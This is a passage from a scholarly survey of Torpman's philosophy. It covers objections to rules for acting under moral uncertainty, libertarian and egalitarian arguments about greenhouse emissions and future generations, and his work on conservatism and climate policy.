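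The result is milder than a money pump. If Theory 1 is true, the agent in the first version still has a 60% chance of getting 5 instead of 4, so she isn't bound to end up worse off. If the paper will shift her credence by more than 0.25, her plan has the higher expected value on both theories. But it would be awkward for a defender of the 2014 paper to dismiss the argument on these grounds, because that paper's main reason for preferring My Favourite Theory to My Favourite Option was that a rule shouldn't lead people into series of choices that are worse on all of their theories.

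She could try to avoid the problem by resolute choice, which means settling on a plan at the start and sticking to it. Before she reads the paper, neither theory permits taking the risky option in both cases. Theory 1 requires the risky option if the paper favours Theory 1 and the safe one otherwise, and Theory 2 requires the reverse. Gustafsson objects that she would be ignoring the new moral evidence if she stuck to either plan, which hardly seems conscientious. He also sees no reason why the moment before she read the paper should have special authority over her later choices.

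He relies here on what he calls decision-tree separability, the principle that whether a choice is conscientious shouldn't depend on options that are no longer open. The principle is plausible, but it also counts against the third and fourth versions of the 2014 rule. Under those versions, what the mink farmer may do today depends on whether he violated a theory yesterday, which in turn depends on what else he could have done yesterday. This conflict arises only when theories tie. No theories tie when the agent in the learning case makes her choices, so the 2014 additions don't help the rule there.

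### Other rules with the same problem

My Favourite Option has the same problem, since it gives the same verdicts in the learning case. Gustafsson extends the argument to several other rules that avoid comparing theories. One is the Borda rule, which MacAskill took from voting theory. On each theory, an option gains a point for every option it beats and loses a point for every option that beats it, and the agent weights these scores by her credences. After she reads the paper, the risky option scores 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and the safe one scores −0.2. She also takes the risk if she follows Lockhart's method or rescales the theories so that the values of the available options vary equally on each theory.

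These last three rules might do better if they were applied to more than the available options. But if they are applied to all possible options, infinities make the scores or scales undefined for theories such as total utilitarianism, which sets no limit on how good an outcome can be. If they are applied to all the plans that were available at the start, the agent plays safe, but her choice then depends on options that are no longer open.

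Gustafsson thinks no rule of this kind can avoid the problem. Without comparisons between theories, we can say only that two theories disagree about the agent's choice after she reads the paper, and that one is slightly more credible. It is hard to see what a conscientious person could do except follow the more credible one. If she does so whatever she reads, and ignores options that are no longer open, she ends up with the worse plan.

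Maximizing expected moral value avoids this, provided the agent keeps the same exchange rate between theories. If she takes the values in the table at face value, she always plays safe. She also avoids the problem with an odd exchange rate. If a unit on Theory 2 is worth a tenth of a unit on Theory 1, she does what Theory 1 requires in both cases. That plan has an expected value of 4.6 on Theory 1 and 2.8 on Theory 2, so compared with always playing safe, it is better according to one theory and worse according to the other.

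Gustafsson still thinks that the exchange rate is arbitrary. But an arbitrary rate gives a person's choices a structure that she can't get by refusing to compare theories, and he concludes that maximizing expected moral value might still be the best approach available. He also leaves open the possibility that rationality requires certainty about morality, which would make it irrational to have credence in more than one theory, though he admits that this doesn't much help someone who is uncertain.

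Torpman does not seem to have answered his former co-author in print. Others have kept looking for rules that avoid comparisons. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, imagine that each theory has a representative who controls a share of the agent's resources equal to the agent's credence in that theory, and that the representatives can make deals. If the agent can't divide her resources, a lottery gives each representative a corresponding chance of deciding for her. She then either follows the result or takes the option the lottery is most likely to select.

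This approach has the same problem if the agent applies it to the two choices in the learning case one at a time. The theories disagree about just two options, so the representatives have nothing to trade. If the agent takes the most likely option, she always takes the risky one, which gives her an expected value of 3.4 on each theory. If she chooses by the lottery, she gets 3.64, which is still less than 4.

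She does better if the representatives bargain over whole plans before she reads the paper. Without a deal, each has an even chance of imposing its own plan, and this gives each an average value of 3.7. Always playing safe gives each a value of 4, so they agree to that plan. Kaczmarek and colleagues have a reason to let the representatives bargain over plans, since they count any plan an agent is able to decide on as one of her options. But once she has read the paper, the theory it favours has a credence of 0.6 and would do better without the deal. She avoids the worse plan only if she keeps to the agreement anyway, and Gustafsson rejects this kind of resolute choice.

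## Climate change and duties to future people

In his work on climate change, Torpman usually asks what a moral theory implies, without claiming that the theory is true. His dissertation does this for libertarianism. Libertarians hold that people own themselves and can come to own other things, and that an act is wrong only if it violates someone's rights. Torpman concludes that the theory requires people to cut their emissions, although libertarians have often argued that governments should do little about the climate.

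### Emissions as trespass

Because nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular person's car, Torpman bases the argument on trespass instead of harm. A boxer who punches a willing opponent harms him without violating his rights, and a burglar who is never noticed violates the owner's rights without harming him. A person's moral boundary encloses her body and her property, and sending anything across it without her consent, even a single molecule, infringes her rights. Greenhouse gases spread quickly through the atmosphere, so everyone's emissions cross other people's boundaries.

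By this standard, someone who shines a torch at a neighbour's house has crossed a boundary too. Some libertarians would relax the standard. Murray Rothbard proposed that gases nobody can detect should not count as crossings, but by that reasoning, molesting someone who sleeps through it would not count either. Eric Mack would exempt minor intrusions that are neither malicious nor wanton, because otherwise people could hardly use what they own. Torpman replies that a man who accidentally scratches a parked car while walking his dog has still crossed the owner's boundary, even if he has an excuse. Torpman keeps the boundaries strict and relies on consent to make ordinary life permissible.

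On Torpman's account, a person who freely does something implicitly consents to others doing the same kind of thing to the same extent. Everyone emits some greenhouse gas in meeting basic needs, so everyone consents to these "subsistence emissions". But people who emit no more than that, including most of the world's poor, don't consent to larger emissions, which therefore cross their boundaries. Torpman finds no excuse for these larger emissions, since people can avoid them and don't make them to prevent a catastrophe or to defend themselves.

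This account of consent is the weakest part of the argument. Torpman accepts that if everyone emitted more than they needed, everyone would implicitly consent to all emissions. The libertarian case against flying would then disappear as the poor grew richer, even though the state of the climate would be worse. He also accepts that if one person cuts her net emissions to zero, everyone else who can do so must follow, because she hasn't consented to any emissions. It is odd that the permissibility of a flight should depend so heavily on how strangers live.

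Paying the victims afterwards doesn't make emissions permissible. Libertarians treat compensation as a remedy for a violation, and some victims of climate change die. Torpman thinks offsetting is more promising. Someone who offsets her emissions causes an equal amount to be removed or avoided, for instance by paying for trees or solar panels. A return flight between New York and London emits more than a tonne of greenhouse gas within hours, but an offsetting project takes much longer to make up for it, so the gas crosses people's boundaries in the meantime. Torpman answers that people object to emissions because of climate change, and a fully offset flight doesn't add to it.

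But people can lose their reason to object without consenting. Torpman insists elsewhere in the argument that only actual consent counts, not the consent people would give in other circumstances, and by that standard an offset flight still seems to be a trespass.

### People who do not exist yet

People who will be born in 2200 cannot consent to anything now. Torpman argues that libertarianism can still protect everyone who will actually live, whenever that is. On this view, someone who throws radioactive waste into the ocean violates the rights of anyone it reaches, even thousands of years later.

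A harder obstacle is the non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit set out in 1984. Each person comes from a particular egg and sperm, so a couple who conceived at a slightly different time would have a different child. Torpman says that his own grandparents would almost certainly never have met if cars had reached the Swedish market at another time, and that his parents would probably not have met if Stockholm had built its subway earlier or later.

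Parfit imagines a community that must choose between depleting its resources and conserving them. Depletion makes life slightly better for two centuries and much worse for many centuries after that. But the policy affects who meets whom and when they have children, so the people who eventually suffer from depletion would never have existed under conservation. If their lives are worth living, depletion has not made them worse off. In Torpman's libertarian version, people who are content with their lives implicitly consent to the choices that led to their existence, so those choices don't violate their rights.

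Torpman finds that two groups of future people can still complain. The first is people whose lives are so bad that they would rather not have been born. The second is people who would have been born whatever the policy, perhaps in the near future or in communities cut off from the rest of the world. Even one valid complaint is enough, because libertarianism forbids violating anyone's rights. The exception for isolated communities is narrow, though, since a changed climate could affect when people there have children, and therefore who is born. Torpman answers that the gases reach these communities before the weather changes. But the people they reach first are already alive, so this answer does little to show that anyone born generations later can complain.

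John Broome has suggested that a single person's emissions are too small to change who is born, at least for a long time. Torpman objects that this could make a Sunday drive impermissible but a nation's coal plants permissible, because only the coal plants emit enough to change who exists.

Torpman may concede too much to the non-identity problem. Parfit's argument shows that nobody is worse off, but on the libertarian theory an act can violate someone's rights without making her worse off, as the burglar does. Torpman rules this out for future people by claiming that contented people consent to whatever their existence depended on, which is hard to believe. A woman whose grandparents met as refugees can be glad to be alive without consenting to the war that displaced them. If Torpman's claim fails, emissions can violate the rights of future people even when those people would not have existed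 without the emissions, and libertarians have stronger duties to future generations than Torpman concludes.

Some versions of libertarianism protect future people in another way, by limiting how much of the natural world anyone may take. On John Locke's version, people must leave enough and as good for others. Left-libertarians require equal shares of natural resources or equal opportunities for well-being. These limits protect whoever comes to exist, so they avoid the non-identity problem. Robert Nozick's version requires only that taking a resource leaves nobody worse off than she would otherwise have been, so the problem arises again.

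Torpman concludes that libertarians may have as many children as they like, provided they violate nobody's rights in doing so. On this view, parents are responsible for a child's emissions only until she is mature enough to own herself, though having more children still makes it harder to stay within the limits on resource use. Olsaretti (2025), in *My Child Whose Emissions*, discusses a much more demanding thesis, that having even one child in an affluent society is morally on a par with a life of heavy consumption and frequent long flights. The argument for that thesis starts by adding the emissions of having a child to the parent's carbon footprint. Torpman's libertarian would leave out whatever the child emits as an adult.

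### Paying for past emissions

People now dead caused part of today's warming. Torpman argues that it doesn't matter if they didn't know they were doing so, because libertarians hold people responsible for everything they cause, including what they didn't foresee. The dead emitters used more than their share of the atmosphere's capacity to absorb greenhouse gases, and so took something they had no right to. Only the wrongdoer has a duty to make up for a wrongful act, but stolen goods are still stolen after they pass to someone else.

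Torpman gives the example of a thief who steals fruit and bakes it into a cake for a friend. The friend is so pleased that she gives some money to a poor neighbour. The friend doesn't own the cake, because it contains stolen fruit, but the neighbour owns the money. Torpman thinks rich people today are like the friend, since they inherited wealth that their ancestors produced by overusing the atmosphere. They can't compensate the original victims, most of whom are dead, so he thinks they should restore what their ancestors used up, by removing greenhouse gases from the air and replanting forests.

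This duty is hard to confine to the rich. Torpman says that if the friend had sold the cake and given the neighbour the proceeds, the neighbour wouldn't own the money either. In an industrial economy, most people's wages, including those of many poor people, come from selling things made with fossil fuels. Torpman relies on a general correlation between wealth and tainted holdings, and leaves it to empirical researchers to work out how much each person owes.

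### Equal shares of the atmosphere

In 2019 Torpman defended emissions egalitarianism, the principle that everyone has an equal right to emit greenhouse gases. Once countries have agreed on a safe limit for total emissions, each person is due the same number of permits, which countries can use or sell. One rival principle gives more permits to those who already depend on high emissions, and another gives more to those with greater needs. Critics such as Simon Caney, Eric Posner and David Weisbach have argued that no good moral reason supports equal shares, but Torpman replies that several moral theories support them.

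Left-libertarians who believe in equal shares of natural resources can treat the atmosphere's absorptive capacity as one of those resources. Utilitarians can favour an equal division of permits because it tends to produce the most welfare, since an extra permit usually benefits someone less if they already have many. Torpman also draws on theories of fairness. A Kantian could will equal shares as a universal rule. People who chose a rule without knowing their place in society, as John Rawls imagined, would not want to risk ending up with the fewest permits. And someone who has to cut a cake and take the last slice will cut it equally.

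Posner and Weisbach object to the utilitarian argument for equal shares because countries differ in wealth and in how badly climate change will affect them, so unequal shares might do more good. Torpman replies that nobody knows exactly who would benefit and by how much, and that money is a better tool for reducing inequality. But a tradable permit is worth money. If an extra dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one, so does an extra permit, which gives utilitarians a reason to give the poor more than an equal share. Torpman also uses a stronger argument from Peter Singer, who thinks that equal shares are simple enough for quarrelling countries to agree on, even if a utilitarian who knew all the consequences would choose differently.

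The fairness arguments are also limited. Torpman acknowledges that other rules might pass the Kantian test, and that people in Rawls's original position might care about being well off overall rather than about permits in particular. He replies to the second point that equal permits could be part of a scheme that helps the worst off.

Torpman looks for agreement between theories here. When theories agree on what to do, someone who is unsure which is true doesn't need My Favourite Theory or any of its rivals. But Torpman mainly shows that the theories are compatible with equal shares. Of those he discusses, only the equal-share form of left-libertarianism clearly requires equal shares. A person who divides her credence among all these theories could still be unsure how to divide the permits.

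Torpman also answers political objections. Caney points out that Brazil, South Africa, India and China want an agreement to take needs into account. Torpman suggests counting past emissions, which would leave poor countries with more permits for the future. Bangladeshis, who emitted about half a tonne each per year, could sell the permits they didn't use. Posner and Weisbach expect rich countries to reject a scheme that would cost them hundreds of billions of dollars. Torpman replies that rich countries needn't buy permits, because they could cut their own emissions or supply poorer countries with clean technology. Both options would also cost rich countries money, and counting past emissions would increase the amount.

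### When to have children

In 2021 Torpman argued that the age at which people have children matters for the climate, even if the number of children stays the same. Suppose everyone lives for 90 years, each couple has two children and everyone emits the same amount. If people become parents at 22.5, a quarter of the way through their lives, the population settles at four generations alive at once. If they wait until 30, it settles at three. With a billion people in each generation, the world then has three billion people instead of four, and its yearly emissions are a quarter lower.

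Torpman adds that having more children later may be better for the climate than having fewer earlier, but this is true only for a time. Suppose two populations each start from one generation of the same size. Couples in the first have two children at age 22.5, and couples in the second have an average of 2.2 at age 30. Each generation in the second population is a tenth larger than the last, and after 120 years that population is permanently larger than the first.

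One objection is that peak warming depends on total emissions over all time, and spreading the same births over a longer period doesn't change that total. Torpman replies that the Earth naturally absorbs about 11 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases a year and that only emissions above this amount contribute to climate change. If people emit more slowly, nature can absorb more of the total.

For carbon dioxide, which causes most of the warming, this reply conflicts with current climate science. The oceans and land plants have absorbed roughly half of what people emit, rather than a fixed amount each year, and they would absorb less as emissions fell. To stop the warming, people have to cut net carbon dioxide emissions to about zero, so 11 billion tonnes a year would be far too much. Slower emissions give the oceans and plants more time to absorb the gas, but they also give the oceans more time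 to warm, and the two effects roughly cancel out. Peak warming therefore depends almost entirely on the total amount emitted.

Methane is different because it breaks down in about a decade and the warming it causes depends mainly on how fast people emit it. A smaller population at any one time would reduce that warming. In his defence of equal permits, Torpman also used 11 billion tonnes as the yearly amount to be divided, but countries could just as well divide whatever total remains.

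Torpman has a better reply to the objection about total emissions. If humanity lasts for a limited time, later parenthood means that fewer people live in total. For example, 900 years can hold 40 generations spaced 22.5 years apart, but only 30 generations spaced 30 years apart. This reply assumes that people keep emitting for as long as humanity lasts, but it can be adapted to a world that reaches net-zero emissions on a fixed date. In that world, a child born 7.5 years later lives 7.5 fewer years before that date, and so adds less to the total. Torpman's conclusion therefore still holds, although his argument about natural absorption doesn't support it.

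Torpman's conclusion is only about emissions. He sets aside the central question of population ethics, whether it is better if more people live. He notes that the world with four generations alive at once might be better overall if people adapted well to climate change, because it would contain more well-being, and worse if they didn't, because it would contain more suffering. He also leaves out biological limits, gender equality and the effects of late parenthood on parents and children, all of which would matter to a couple deciding when to have a child.

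### Responsibility and conservatism

Torpman has since worked on how to attribute emissions. When a factory makes goods for export, for instance, its emissions could count as those of the country where it stands or of the country that buys the goods. His proposal, "inducement-based emissions accounting", appeared in a collection from the Institute for Futures Studies (2023). At Stockholm University's *Higher Seminar in Practical Philosophy* (2024), he presented a paper on outcome responsibility, which he distinguishes from moral responsibility and from merely causing something. He argues that people can be responsible for outcomes they could not foresee and that this responsibility comes in degrees. He also discusses whether it can pass from one agent to another. If it can, that might be another way to hold people today responsible for their ancestors' emissions.

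Torpman's current project is about conservatives, who often oppose climate policy. He and four colleagues from philosophy, political science and psychology are studying which ethical principles conservatism contains, which climate policies follow from them, and what people of different ideologies think of those policies. According to the Institute for Futures Studies, a practical goal is to remove "unfounded ideological stumbling blocks" to a low-carbon economy.

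In *En konservativ etik?* ("A Conservative Ethics?"), Torpman (2025) proposes a moral theory for conservatives on which an act is permissible if and only if it preserves the traditions, lives, order, stability and nature in one's own nation or in other nations with similar values. On this theory only humans matter for their own sake, but forests and species can deserve protection as part of the natural and historical surroundings that conservatives value. The theory also implies that people should both protect valuable things and refrain from destroying them. If these duties conflict, refraining from destruction takes priority.

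That priority could hinder climate policy. Someone who opposes a wind farm in an old landscape can say that building it would destroy one valuable thing to preserve another. Her opponent can answer that a coal plant destroys valuable things too. Torpman doesn't rank the values, so the theory doesn't settle the dispute. In *Climate policies for conservatives*, an Institute for Futures Studies interview, he acknowledges that conservative values can conflict, and he advises socialist and green parties to design climate measures that don't contradict conservative and liberal values.

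Conservatives may oppose climate policy partly because they feel threatened, and not only on principle. Jylhä, Stanley and colleagues (2025) test this idea in *Conservative Opposition to Climate Policy May be Partially Threat-Based*. People who fear for their jobs or way of life may care more about how a policy would affect their town than about whether it follows from conservative ethics.
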